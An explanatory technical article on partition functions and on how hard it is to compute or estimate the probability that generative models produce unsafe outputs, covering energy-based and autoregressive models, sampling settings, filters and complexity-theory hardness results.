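# Partition functions and the probability of unsafe outputs in generative models

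## What a normalised probability is and which ones an audit needs

A generative model produces text, images or other data by drawing at random from a probability distribution over its possible outputs. The same prompt can therefore lead to a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on the next, and a safety evaluator may want to know the probability of a harmful answer. The probabilities of all the outputs the model could produce must add up to 1. Some models are built to meet this condition. Others give each output only a relative score, which must be divided by the sum of all the scores to get a probability. Physicists call this sum the partition function and write it as Z.

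If a model has only eight possible outputs, Z is a sum of eight terms and is easy to compute. For text, Z is a sum over every text the model could write, which is far too many to add term by term. Today's language models mostly avoid computing Z in this form. But an evaluator needs a similar sum to find the probability of unsafe outputs in general, which usually matters more than the probability of one particular output.

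### Scores, energies and Z

Suppose a model outputs three bits, from 000 to 111. Each output starts with a score of 1, which doubles for every neighbouring pair of bits that agrees. The outputs 000 and 111 have two agreeing pairs, so they score 4 each. The four outputs with one agreeing pair (001, 011, 100 and 110) score 2 each, and 010 and 101 score 1 each. The eight scores sum to Z = 18, so the probability of 111 is 4/18, or about 22%.

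An output probability is the probability of one fully specified output, such as 111. An event probability is the total probability of all outputs with a given property, which equals the sum of those outputs' scores divided by the sum of all outputs' scores. Suppose the unsafe outputs are those whose first and last bits are both 1, namely 111 and 101. Their scores sum to 5 and the scores of all outputs sum to 18, so the probability of an unsafe output is 5/18, about 28%.

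Machine-learning papers usually start from the energy of an output, a real number E(y) from which the score follows as exp(−E(y)). Low energy means high probability: the energy of 111 is −2 ln 2, about −1.39, and the energy of 101 is 0. An energy-based model is a model that supplies the energies and leaves the division still to do. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, define it by

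P(y) = exp(−E(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(−E(y)) over all outputs y.

Energies are attractive because almost any function that returns one number per output will serve as one, including a large neural network that reads the whole output at once. The designer never has to make the numbers add up to a particular total, but anyone who later needs a probability has to normalise them. Z also means nothing by itself, since multiplying all eight scores by 10 raises Z to 180 and leaves every probability unchanged.

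In the three-bit model, the score is a product of two factors, one for each neighbouring pair. An energy-based model whose score is a product of factors is called a graphical model. It can be drawn as a graph with a dot for each variable and lines joining the variables that share a factor. The lines show which parts of an output influence each other directly. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (Ou, 2022) uses "energy-based model" and "undirected graphical model" as two names for one class. That is fair, since every dot can always be joined to every other, but the graph only helps when most of the lines are missing. A Boltzmann machine, a neural network design from the 1980s, is a graphical model over binary units with a weight for each pair of units and a bias for each unit. The three-bit model is a very small Boltzmann machine with two equal weights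 and no biases.

An autoregressive model gets to a normalised probability by a different road. It produces the output token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at every step it has a complete set of next-token probabilities that sum to 1. The probability of a whole output y in reply to a prompt x is the product of the steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

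The three-bit distribution fits this form too. The first bit is 1 with probability 1/2, and each later bit repeats the one before it with probability 2/3. The probability of 111 is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/18, as before, and the calculation doesn't use Z.

The probability that the second bit is 1, given that the first is 1, is 2/3, because the scores of the outputs that begin with 1 sum to 9 and the two outputs that begin with 11 account for 6 of that. Computing a next-bit probability from an energy requires summing over every possible continuation, and Dai and Du point out that this sum is in general as intractable as Z. Autoregressive models avoid the sum by learning next-token probabilities directly from data, so it no longer matters whether those probabilities match any underlying energy.

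A language model computes a small partition function at each step. The network gives every token in the vocabulary a real-valued score, and softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum. This sum takes little compute, since typical vocabularies have 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to Aboulalaâ (2026) in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) notes, in contrasting the two families, that because the probabilities at each step sum to 1, the probabilities of all outputs do too. This requires generation to end with probability 1, as Aboulalaâ states. Otherwise, some of the probability goes to infinite texts. A cap on output length ensures that generation ends, but the evaluator must count truncated outputs as outputs for the total to be 1.

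### Four numbers an audit could report

An evaluator also needs a judge, the classifier, model or person that decides whether an output is unsafe. J(x, y) is 1 if the judge labels y unsafe as a reply to x, and 0 otherwise. In the three-bit example, the first bit is the prompt and the other two are the model's reply.

The narrowest number is the probability of one named output, P(y | x). It suits harms that an evaluator can write down in advance, such as a password that appeared in the training data or a particular person's home address. On prompt 1, the reply 11 has probability 4/9. (With real tokens there is a wrinkle. The same visible text can often arise from several token sequences, so the probability of a text is already a small sum.)

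Mostly, though, nobody can list the harmful texts, and the evaluator wants the event probability on one prompt:

Σ P(y | x) J(x, y), over all replies y.

On prompt 1 the unsafe replies are 11 and 01, and their probabilities sum to 5/9. Such a total can be large even when every reply in it is extremely rare, because there are a great many ways to phrase the same dangerous instructions. A 40-token reply in which each token had probability one half has a probability of about 1 in 10¹², whether or not it is harmful.

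An audit also can't rely on inspecting only the model's most likely reply. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared the probabilities of language models' answers with their correctness on six benchmarks. More probable answers were often correct when compared across different questions, but probability was a poor guide to correctness among repeated answers to the same question. They studied correctness rather than safety, but it seems likely that an auditor would also learn little about a model's other answers to a prompt from its most likely one.

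Deployed models receive many prompts, so a developer or regulator may want a third number, the event probability over a population of prompts. It is the average of the one-prompt event probabilities, weighted by how often each prompt occurs:

Σ D(x) Σ P(y | x) J(x, y), where D(x) is the share of prompts that are x.

If half of all prompts are 1, the probability of an unsafe output is 1/2 × 5/9 = 5/18, the same as in the original model. Prompt 0 contributes nothing because an unsafe output has to begin with 1. If only a tenth of prompts are 1, the probability falls to 1/18, even though the model has not changed. A published rate of unsafe outputs is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the prompts used, and the rate on adversarial prompts can differ from the rate on ordinary traffic by any factor.

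Sometimes an evaluator needs only to compare two outputs, for instance a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request. The ratio of their probabilities can be computed without Z, because Z divides both and cancels. In the three-bit model, the scores alone show that 111 is 4 times as probable as 101. However, the ratio does not show how probable either output is. It would still be 4 if the probabilities were four in a billion and one in a billion. Z also cancels only when both outputs come from the same model and the same prompt. Two prompts generally have different partition functions, and so do two versions of a model, so scores alone cannot show that a new version has become less likely to produce a given text.

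### What each class of model gives directly

| Model class | Probability of one named output | Ratio of two outputs, same prompt | Event probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive language model | Exact, from one pass over the output | Exact | Needs a sum over all unsafe outputs |
| Boltzmann machine or other graphical model, no hidden variables | Needs Z | Exact | Needs Z and the sum over unsafe outputs |
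| Residual energy-based text model | Needs a Z for each prompt | Exact | Needs both sums, for each prompt |
| Reward-tilted distribution | Needs a Z for each prompt | Exact, if the base model's probabilities are available | Needs both sums, for each prompt |
| Normalising flow | Exact density | Exact | Needs an integral over unsafe outputs |
| Diffusion model for images | Density, by numerical integration | From two numerical densities | Needs an integral over unsafe outputs |
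| Masked diffusion model for text | Lower bound | Not available from the bounds | Needs a sum over all unsafe outputs |

No class of model gives the total probability of unsafe outputs directly, and the average of that probability over a population of prompts is even harder to obtain. For an autoregressive model the denominator is 1, but the numerator is still a sum over every unsafe output. The theory of partition functions is relevant to language models because of this sum.

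The residual energy-based text model shows how quickly Z gets out of hand. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, took an ordinary autoregressive language model and multiplied its output probabilities by a correction:

P(y | x) = P_LM(y | x) exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x).

Deng and colleagues computed the energy E with a second network, trained to tell human text from the language model's own. Because that network reads the whole passage, it can penalise faults that no single next-token choice reveals. Each passage continued a 120-token prompt by 40 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,096, so Z(x) is a sum over 50,096⁴⁰ outputs, about 10¹⁸⁸. In theory, perfect training would make Z(x) equal to 1, but they could not guarantee perfect training, so they estimated Z(x).

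Their way of generating text raises a second difficulty for an audit. They drew a batch of candidates from the language model and then picked one at random with weights exp(−E). This matches the model's formula only as the batch grows without limit. With a finite batch, the text comes from a distribution somewhere between the plain language model and the corrected one, and Dai and Du note that this distribution's probabilities are intractable. An evaluator has to report on either this distribution or the corrected model, and this distribution seems the better choice because it produces the text.

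A reward-tilted distribution has the same algebra with a different motive. It starts from a base model P₀ and shifts probability towards outputs with a high reward r, which might measure helpfulness or safety:

P*(y | x) = P₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

The number λ sets how strongly the reward counts. If the reward cuts the score of every unsafe three-bit output to a tenth of its value, the unsafe scores sum to 0.5 and all the scores sum to 13.5. The probability of an unsafe output then drops from 5/18 to 1/27, or about 3.7%.

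For continuous data, any one exact image has probability zero, so we have to use a density, which is a probability per unit of volume. A normalising flow turns simple random noise into data through an invertible function, and Dai and Du show that its Z is exactly 1. Diffusion models, which turn noise into data by removing the noise gradually, learn the direction in which the density rises at each noise level but never output the density itself. One can recover it, with some numerical error, by integrating a differential equation from the data back to the noise. For text, masked diffusion models fill in hidden tokens in random order, and their training objective gives a lower bound on an output's probability. This is less useful for safety work than an upper bound, because it can show that a harmful output is likely but not that it is rare.

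### Energy-based systems in 2025 and 2026

How often an evaluator meets a raw partition function depends on the type of model. According to Aboulalaâ, most generative AI uses autoregressive models for text and code, and diffusion models for images, audio and video. Energy-based systems have also drawn interest over the past couple of years, mostly in research.

The purest recent example is an image generator. In *Scaling Transformer Energy-Based Models for High Quality Image Synthesis*, Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026) trained a transformer to assign energies to compressed versions of photographs and generated images at 256 and 512 pixels a side. Their model has an actual partition function, Z, but generating images does not require computing it.

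Language models are a more mixed case. In *OpenEBFM*, Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) released open-weight language models of up to 1.03 billion parameters, which they call energy-based foundation models. For each new token, the system draws a random internal vector, moves it towards lower energy, and feeds it to an ordinary softmax over the vocabulary. The energy influences the text but doesn't define its probability, so no partition function over texts arises, though an exact next-token probability would require averaging over all the random starting vectors. *NRGPT* (2025) recasts a GPT-style network's computation as movement across an energy landscape and tests the approach on Shakespeare, nested-list exercises and web text. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) introduced networks that Dai and Du describe as learning energies over inputs and candidate predictions,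 and improving a prediction by lowering its energy.

The most striking scores come from puzzles. In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) solved 99.9% of a hard Sudoku set with 1.8 million parameters. In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, Whittington (2026) solved 99.996% of the same set with a 1980s-style energy trained for 42 milliseconds. He sensibly concluded that such puzzles are a poor test of whether a reasoning method will scale. At least one commercial product exists, Logical Intelligence's Kona. TWiT's *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a largely machine-written summary of an interview with the company's strategy chief, gives too little detail to show what probabilities, if any, Kona defines.

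Several of these systems search for a low-energy answer instead of sampling in proportion to exp(−E), so even an exact value of exp(−E)/Z would not give the probability that a user sees a particular output. For these systems, the probability of an unsafe output is the probability that a search from a random starting point leads to one.

### Settings, filters and training

Partition functions over whole texts turn up more often in what developers build around language models. It helps to know which additions create one.

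An output's probability stays easy to compute under temperature and top-p sampling, because both rescale the next-token probabilities to add up to 1 at every step. Temperature sampling raises each probability to a power α (the inverse of the temperature) and divides by the new sum over the vocabulary. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold p, drops the others and rescales. Both change the output probabilities, however, so an audit of a model at one setting does not cover it at another. With p = 0.6, the three-bit model keeps both options for the first bit and after that keeps only the repeat, so it can produce only 000 and 111. The probability of the unsafe event rises from 5/18 to 1/2, while 101 becomes impossible.

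Some recent methods raise the probabilities of whole outputs to a power, sampling from P(y | x)^α / Z(x), where Z(x) sums over all outputs. This favours answers that are likely as wholes. Zenn and Geiping show that no single token-level temperature reproduces this distribution except in special cases. In an example from Dai and Du, token A leads to one completion with probability 0.4, token B leads to three completions with probability 0.2 each, and α = 2. Token-level temperature gives A a weight of 0.4² and B a weight of 0.6², so B has a probability of about 69%. The whole-output version gives A a weight of 0.4² and B a weight of 3 × 0.2², so A has a probability of about 57%.

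A filter that rejects some outputs and draws again also introduces a new Z, which is the filter's acceptance rate. The accepted outputs keep their relative probabilities, and each is divided by this rate. If a filter on the three-bit model blocks 101, it accepts 17/18 of all draws. The only unsafe output left is 111, whose probability rises to 4/17, so the probability of the unsafe event falls from 28% to about 24%. If the filter mistakenly blocked the harmless 000 instead, it would accept 14/18 of draws and the probability of the unsafe event would rise to 5/14, about 36%. A resampling filter with enough false alarms can therefore make a system less safe. A filter that replaces blocked outputs with a fixed refusal doesn't have this effect, because the blocked probability goes to the refusal and nothing is rescaled. Dai and Du give the expected number of draws per accepted output as one over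 the acceptance rate. This is close to one for a filter that passes nearly everything, but an impractical one billion for a filter that passes one output in a billion.

Developers commonly fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The mathematical optimum of that procedure is the reward-tilted distribution, which is normalised by Z. The trained network only approximates this target, and Dai and Du warn that when it cannot match the target it may concentrate on a few of the high-probability regions. The network is still autoregressive, so its next-token probabilities sum to 1 at each step, and the probability of any named output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An evaluator should therefore take probabilities from the trained model, not from the formula for the target. In the three-bit case, the formula gives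 an unsafe probability of 1/27, but training does not guarantee that the model will have that probability.

### Deciding and counting

The long sum over unsafe outputs remains, and complexity theory classifies how hard such sums are. Take the logical formula "(a or b) and (not-b or c)", where each letter is true (1) or false (0). The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows only as a polynomial in the problem's size. NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution that fast. Deciding whether this formula has a solution is in NP, because it is quick to check that a = b = c = 1 works. For formulas in general, nobody has published a method that finds solutions in polynomial time, and trying all 2ⁿ settings of n variables soon becomes impractical. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the matching problems of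 counting the solutions. This formula has four, namely abc = 100, 101, 011 and 111. Anyone who knows the count also knows whether a solution exists, so counting is at least as hard as deciding. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary formula. Computing a partition function is #P-hard in general, because a model that scored every solution 1 and everything else 0 would have a Z equal to the count.

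A fast exact method for any #P-hard problem would prove that P = NP. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has publicly proved it, and Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, still treated the question as open on 28 November 2026. Five days earlier, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had proved a closely related algebraic statement, VP ≠ VNP, which says that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a sum over all the ways to pick one entry from each row and column of a matrix. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that complexity theorists have regarded that result since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. It does not settle P ≠ NP, so the case against fast exact computation of Z still rests on a very widely held but unproved assumption.

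## What the hardness theorems prove

A sum with a huge number of terms can still be easy to compute. Suppose the three-bit model grows to n bits in a row, and the score still doubles for every neighbouring pair that agrees. Each bit after the first either agrees with the one before it, which contributes a factor of 2, or disagrees, which contributes a factor of 1, so adding a bit multiplies the sum by 3. The first bit has two possible values, so Z is 2 × 3ⁿ⁻¹. For a thousand bits, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ terms and equals 2 × 3⁹⁹⁹.

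The hardness theorems prove that, if P ≠ NP, not every model has a fast method for computing its probabilities. To prove this, theorists take a problem that nobody expects to solve quickly, such as counting the solutions of a logical formula, and restate it as a question about a model's probabilities. A fast method for computing those probabilities would then solve the original problem quickly too.

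### Turning a formula into an energy function

The formula (v1 or v2) and (not v1 or v3) is the one from the previous section with its variables renamed. Its two bracketed parts are called clauses. An assignment gives each variable the value 0 or 1, and the formula's four solutions are the assignments 010, 011, 101 and 111.

Now let the eight assignments be the outputs of an energy-based model. An output's energy is 4 ln 2 (about 2.77) times the number of clauses it breaks, so each broken clause divides its score by 16. The four solutions score 1 each, and the other four assignments, which break one clause each, score 1/16 each. The partition function is therefore 4 + 4/16 = 4.25, which rounds down to 4, the number of solutions.

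For n variables, a penalty of (n + 1) ln 2 is always enough. Each non-solution then scores at most 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, and there are at most 2ⁿ of them, so together they add at most 1/2 to Z. The energy function stays short, with one factor per clause, so this is an ordinary graphical model. Anyone who could compute Z quickly for every graphical model could therefore quickly count the solutions of every formula.

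Valiant defined the class #P in 1979 and proved that this counting problem is complete for it, meaning that the problem is in #P and is at least as hard as every other problem there. Toda showed in 1989 that a fast way to count solutions would also give a fast way to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes that starts with P and NP. Exact counting is therefore probably much harder than the problems in NP. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2019) recounts both results.

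Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is easy. Each clause in the example contains two variables, and a fast algorithm can solve formulas made only of such clauses. Roth (1993) proved in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* that counting is intractable even for several kinds of formula that are this easy to solve, and that approximate counting is also intractable for most of them. His results cover Bayesian belief networks, which are graphical models drawn with arrows.

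### The proof for autoregressive models

An autoregressive model has no partition function over whole outputs to compute, but *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that computing the total probability of all outputs with a very simple property can be just as hard. The theorem covers models that have a short description and whose next-token probabilities are fractions computable exactly in polynomial time, so each step of generation is easy.

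The proof builds one such model for each formula. The model's vocabulary has five tokens: 0, 1, two fillers and an end token. For a formula with m variables, the model works as follows.

1. It writes m bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. Every assignment therefore has probability 1/2ᵐ.
2. It checks whether the bits satisfy the formula, which is quick. If they do, it writes the end token with certainty, and the output stops at length m + 1.
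3. If they don't, it writes one of the two fillers, each with probability 1/2, and then the end token. The output stops at length m + 2.

The probability of stopping at length m + 1 is the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ. Computing it exactly is therefore as hard as counting the solutions, which is #P-hard.

For the example formula, m is 3. The model stops at length 4 after writing 010, 011, 101 or 111, and at length 5 after writing 000, 001, 100 or 110. Each assignment has probability 1/8, so the model stops at length 4 with probability 4/8. If a judge labelled every four-token output unsafe, this would be the probability of an unsafe output.

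That judge only has to count tokens, so all the difficulty comes from the model, but difficulty can also come from the judge. *Sampling Markov Models under Constraints* (Rivaud and Pachet, 2018) proves that the event probability is still #P-hard for Markov chains, in which each token depends only on a fixed number of tokens before it, when the event is a match with any of several patterns. The model can be as simple as a series of coin flips. Each clause gets one pattern, which matches the assignments that break that clause. In the example, 000 and 001 break the first clause while 100 and 110 break the second. No assignment breaks both, so we can add the matches to get 2 + 2 = 4. In larger formulas, one assignment may break dozens of clauses, and adding up the matches counts it dozens of times. A judge that flags a text for matching anything on a long list of forbidden patterns creates the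 same overlap problem.

In Pachet and Roy's model, each solution gives an output with probability 1/8, while each non-solution's probability is split between the two fillers, giving two outputs with probability 1/16 each. The most probable output therefore contains a solution whenever one exists. So finding a model's most probable output, as an audit might try to do, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

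### Exact values, relative error and additive error

The theorems so far show only that the exact probability of a harmful output is hard to compute, and evaluators don't need an exact value. Whether an approximation is easy to compute depends on how much error is allowed and how that error is measured.

Suppose a method guarantees an estimate within a factor of 10 of the true probability. If the formula has no solution, the probability of stopping early is 0, and the only number within a factor of 10 of 0 is 0. If there is a solution, the estimate has to be positive. The estimate thus reveals whether the formula has a solution, which is an NP-hard question, and a factor of a trillion would reveal it just as well. The same goes for any guarantee of relative error below 100%. (At 100% the guarantee is empty, because an estimate of zero always meets it.)

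The hardness result still holds when every token has a positive probability, as it does in real language models because they use softmax. Let the model stop early after a non-solution with probability 1/4ᵐ instead of 0. The total probability of stopping early is then 1/4ᵐ if the formula has no solutions and at least 1/2ᵐ if it has one or more. These differ by a factor of at least 2ᵐ, so for large formulas an estimate accurate to within any fixed factor still tells the two cases apart.

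Additive error is much easier to control if one can draw samples. An evaluator draws n outputs and reports the fraction that are unsafe. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this fraction is off by ε or more to at most

2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting ε to 0.01 and the chance of a larger error to 5% gives n = ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 samples. This number does not depend on the size of the model, the length of the output or the true probability, and it also holds for Pachet and Roy's model. If a formula with 100 variables has one solution, the probability of stopping early is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The samples will almost certainly contain no early stop, and the resulting estimate of 0 will be well within 0.01 of the truth, but it can't be used to tell whether a solution exists.

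This guarantee is weak for rare harms. An additive error of 0.01 cannot separate one harmful output in a million from none, or from one in a thousand. The required number of samples also grows with the square of the precision, so an error of 0.0001 takes about 184 million. (Tighter limits are available when the samples contain few or no unsafe outputs.)

Estimating a count with additive error is as hard as exact counting when the allowed error is small enough. Chakraborty and colleagues show this by turning a formula with n variables and N solutions into a larger formula with exactly (N + 2ⁿ)² solutions. For the example, where n = 3 and N = 4, that is (4 + 8)² = 144. Suppose a method gets this count right to within 4, so its answer is between 140 and 148. The square root is then between 11.8 and 12.2, which rounds to 12, and subtracting 8 gives the exact answer of 4. If the larger formula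 has 100 variables, this works with an error of up to 2⁴⁸ out of 2¹⁰⁰ assignments. As a probability, that error is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so estimating the probability to within 10⁻¹⁶ is as hard as counting exactly, although estimating it to within 0.01 is easy.

Regulators may prefer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the probability of an unsafe output is below one in a million. In the worst case, this is no easier than computing the probability itself, because if a method could answer such questions for any threshold, about n answers would determine the number of solutions by repeatedly halving the range. Chakraborty and colleagues find that the question gets much easier if either answer is acceptable when the true probability lies between the threshold and a little under a quarter of it.

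| Guarantee on an event probability | Autoregressive model | Energy-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Within a fixed factor (relative error) | NP-hard in general | NP-hard in general |
| Within 0.01, with 95% confidence (additive error) | About 18,400 samples | About 18,400 samples if a fast sampler exists; NP-hard in general |

### Why an energy-based model may be hard to sample

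An energy-based model assigns scores to outputs but, unlike an autoregressive model, doesn't come with a way to sample them. The outputs that have nearly all the probability can be hard to find using only the scores.

To see this, we can raise the penalty in the formula model until the non-solutions have almost no score, then add one harmless output with a score of 0.01. If the formula has N solutions, the probability of drawing one is N/(N + 0.01). This is 0 when N is 0 and at least 99% otherwise (in the example it is 4/4.01, or 99.75%). A fast sampler would therefore almost always find a solution to a solvable formula on the first draw. Estimating this probability, even to within 0.4, would also determine whether a solution exists. *Probabilistic Inference*, a textbook section, gives the general result for belief networks. Once some variables have known values, it is NP-hard to estimate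 the probability of another to within any absolute error below 0.5, the error guaranteed by always answering one half.

*Restricted Boltzmann Machines are Hard to Approximately Evaluate or Simulate* (Long and Servedio, 2010) proved similar results for a model that people train in practice. A restricted Boltzmann machine has visible units, which form the output, and hidden units, with weights only between the two groups. Since the hidden units don't interact with each other, the score of any visible output is easy to compute, and all the difficulty is in computing Z. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can estimate an output's probability to within a factor of eᴷⁿ for every such machine, where n is the number of visible units and K is any constant. With K = 1 and 100 visible units, that factor is about 10⁴³.

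The proof relies on weights that may grow faster than the number of units. Z has up to 4ⁿ terms, so it lies between its largest term and 4ⁿ times that term. When the exponent of the largest term grows faster than n, the factor of 4ⁿ is small by comparison, and an estimate of Z gives the approximate size of that exponent. Alon and Naor had already proved that the largest exponent is NP-hard to approximate closely. The theorem still holds when there are no more hidden units than visible ones, but it doesn't cover machines whose weights stay small.

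Long and Servedio also showed that sampling is hard, on the slightly stronger assumption that randomised algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems quickly either. No fast method can produce, for every restricted Boltzmann machine, a sampler that gets the probability of every event right to within 1/12, or about 8 percentage points. For the worst of these machines, no reasonable amount of computation would produce the 18,400 samples.

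Partition functions are easier to estimate for some other families of models. An Ising model is a graphical model, from the physics of magnets, in which each unit points up or down. It is ferromagnetic if neighbouring units are more likely to point the same way, as in the three-bit model. Jerrum and Sinclair (1993) found a polynomial-time randomised algorithm that estimates Z for ferromagnetic Ising models to any chosen relative error. Blanca, Chen and colleagues (2020) note in *Hardness of Identity Testing for Restricted Boltzmann Machines and Potts models* that exact computation of partition functions is #P-hard even on restricted classes of graphs. It can therefore be easy to estimate a model's Z to within 1% even when computing it exactly is intractable.

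If neighbours prefer to differ, their preferences can conflict, because three units that are all neighbours can't all differ from each other. Finding the best arrangement is then a well-known hard problem called maximum cut. In *The computational hardness of counting in two-spin models on d-regular graphs*, Sly and Sun (2012) studied graphs where every unit has the same number of neighbours. They proved that estimating Z and approximate sampling are both NP-hard when the interactions are strong enough for distant units to keep influencing each other on an infinite tree. Together with earlier work by others, this classifies almost all models of this type, and fast approximation is possible outside the hard region except right at the border. The difficulty depends on the sign and strength of the weights, not on the number of outputs.

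A fast sampler doesn't make a small relative error easy to achieve either. *Approximating Pairwise Correlations in the Ising Model* (2018) considers the covariance between two units, which measures how strongly they vary together. In the ferromagnetic case, repeated sampling easily estimates the covariance to within an additive error. But when the covariance is tiny, as it can be for distant units, a small relative error requires a different method.

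### Approximate counting with an NP oracle

Approximating within a relative error is NP-hard, and computing exact values is #P-hard. The difference in difficulty is large. An NP oracle, an imaginary subroutine that instantly reports whether a formula has a solution, would be enough for approximate counting, but Toda's theorem suggests that it would not be enough for exact counting.

The usual method adds random parity constraints to the formula. Each constraint requires a random subset of the variables to contain an even or odd number of 1s, and removes half of the solutions on average. In the example, the constraint that v2 and v3 together contain an even number of 1s keeps 011 and 111 and removes 010 and 101. The program keeps adding constraints until the oracle finds that no solution is left. If this typically happens after about k constraints, the original formula has roughly 2ᵏ solutions,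 and more repetitions improve the estimate.

Stockmeyer (1983) showed that a deterministic algorithm can count approximately with an oracle one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani (1986) built on this result to show that a randomised algorithm needs only an NP oracle. The threshold question with a gap is easier still, because the number of oracle calls depends only on the confidence required.

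No real NP oracle exists, but programs called SAT solvers often find solutions to very large formulas. Chakraborty and colleagues report that approximate counters built on these solvers handle formulas with almost a million variables and still guarantee a bound on their error. That scale is impressive for circuits and small models, but a large language model performs billions of multiplications for each token, so a formula describing the computation of even a short reply bit by bit would be far larger.

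### When counting and sampling are equally hard

Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani also proved that approximate counting and approximate sampling are equally hard for self-reducible problems. A problem is self-reducible if fixing one variable leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. Formulas have this property, since setting v1 to 1 in the example leaves a formula in v2 and v3.

We can count the example formula's solutions with a sampler. We first draw random solutions and record how many have v1 = 1. The true fraction is 1/2. We then fix v1 = 1 and sample from the remaining solutions, 101 and 111. Half of these have v2 = 1, and fixing that too leaves only 111, so the last fraction is 1. The product, 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4, is the fraction of all solutions that 111 makes up, so there are 4 solutions. With n variables, this takes only n rounds of sampling, but each fraction has to be accurate because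 errors multiply from one round to the next.

An algorithm that counts solutions can also sample them. It counts the solutions with v1 = 0 and those with v1 = 1, chooses a value for v1 with probability proportional to its count, then fixes v1 and repeats the process for v2 and each later variable. An autoregressive model generates output the same way, and here the counts determine the next-bit probabilities.

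This equivalence also holds for autoregressive models, even though they are easy to sample and their event probabilities are hard to compute. The sampler draws from all outputs, whose total probability is 1, while an evaluator wants the total probability of the unsafe ones. The corresponding sampling problem is to draw only unsafe outputs, in proportion to their probabilities, and that can be very hard.

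Kim, Thonet and colleagues prove a closely related theorem in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024), about filters that reject an output and draw again. If P ≠ NP, then for some autoregressive model and some fast test, no efficient autoregressive model exactly reproduces the distribution of the accepted outputs. In their construction, the original model generates a hard problem and then a candidate answer, and the test accepts only correct answers. A model that produced the accepted outputs directly would have to generate only problems that have solutions, so it would have to determine which problems have them.

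The equivalence also has exceptions in practice. According to Randall and Wilson's *Sampling Spin Configurations of an Ising System* (1999), Jerrum and Sinclair's algorithm for ferromagnetic Ising models did not directly give a sampler, because fixing variables could make the model no longer ferromagnetic. Randall and Wilson found a way around this and gave the first polynomial-time sampler that provably works for every ferromagnetic Ising model.

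Easy sampling doesn't guarantee that the probability of a given output is easy to compute. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2021) points out that energy-based models lack efficient sampling, while autoregressive models with hidden variables lack an efficient way to compute the probability of a given text. A language model that reasons in private before replying is a hidden-variable model if the evaluator counts only the reply as the output. The probability of a reply is then a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. The evaluator can compute the probability of one chain of reasoning and its reply together but, in general, can't compute the probability of the reply alone.

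### Partition functions that no algorithm can compute

All these sums are finite, so a computer with unlimited time could compute them. *On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions In Energy-Based Sequence Models* (Lin and McCarthy, 2022) shows that partition functions can be uncomputable if outputs can be of any length.

Lin and McCarthy give every string of n bits a score of 1/3ⁿ⁺¹. There are 2ⁿ such strings for each n, so the scores over all lengths sum to exactly 1. They then pick a computer program and add a bonus, say 1, to the score of any string that is a complete and correct record of that program running until it halts. Checking whether a string is such a record is quick. There is one such record if the program halts and none if it runs forever, so Z, the sum of all the scores, is either 2 or 1. Computing Z would therefore reveal whether the program halts, and Turing proved that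 no algorithm can determine this for every program. Approximation fails too, because a larger bonus makes the ratio between the two possible values of Z as large as one likes. Lin and McCarthy prove that no randomised algorithm can guarantee an estimate within any fixed factor, even if it only has to succeed two times in three.

If the standard axioms of mathematics are consistent, there is a single model for which nobody can use them to prove whether Z is 1 or 2. This model gives bonus weight to a record of a search that halts only if it finds a contradiction in the axioms.

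Transformers can compute such scores, but the proof assumes unlimited arithmetic precision and unlimited length. Deployed language models cap output length, which makes Z a finite sum again, though an enormous one. Even without a cap, if an autoregressive model is certain to stop, an evaluator can approximate the probability of unsafe outputs, because ignoring very long outputs adds only a small additive error.

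The newest result is about deep Boltzmann machines, which have several layers of hidden units, so hidden units interact with each other. *Going deep, reaching further* (Reinhart and De les Coves, 2026) proves that some of these models can represent, with a reasonable number of units, distributions whose probabilities are proportional to #P-hard partition functions. Restricted Boltzmann machines cannot, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to a finite number of levels. This extra expressive power can make deep models harder to audit. In a restricted machine, the ratio of two outputs' probabilities is easy to compute because Z cancels, but in these deep models the scores can themselves be #P-hard sums, so the ratio may be hard too. The theorem does not establish whether training would ever produce such a model.

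### From the theorems to one trained model

None of the complexity theorems applies directly to an evaluator's single trained model. They rule out a fast method that works for every model in an infinite family. For a fixed model, prompt and length cap, the probability of an unsafe output is a single number that a very short program can print, though possibly nobody knows which program does so. Complexity theory measures how computing time grows as problems get larger, so its formal results do not cover a single case.

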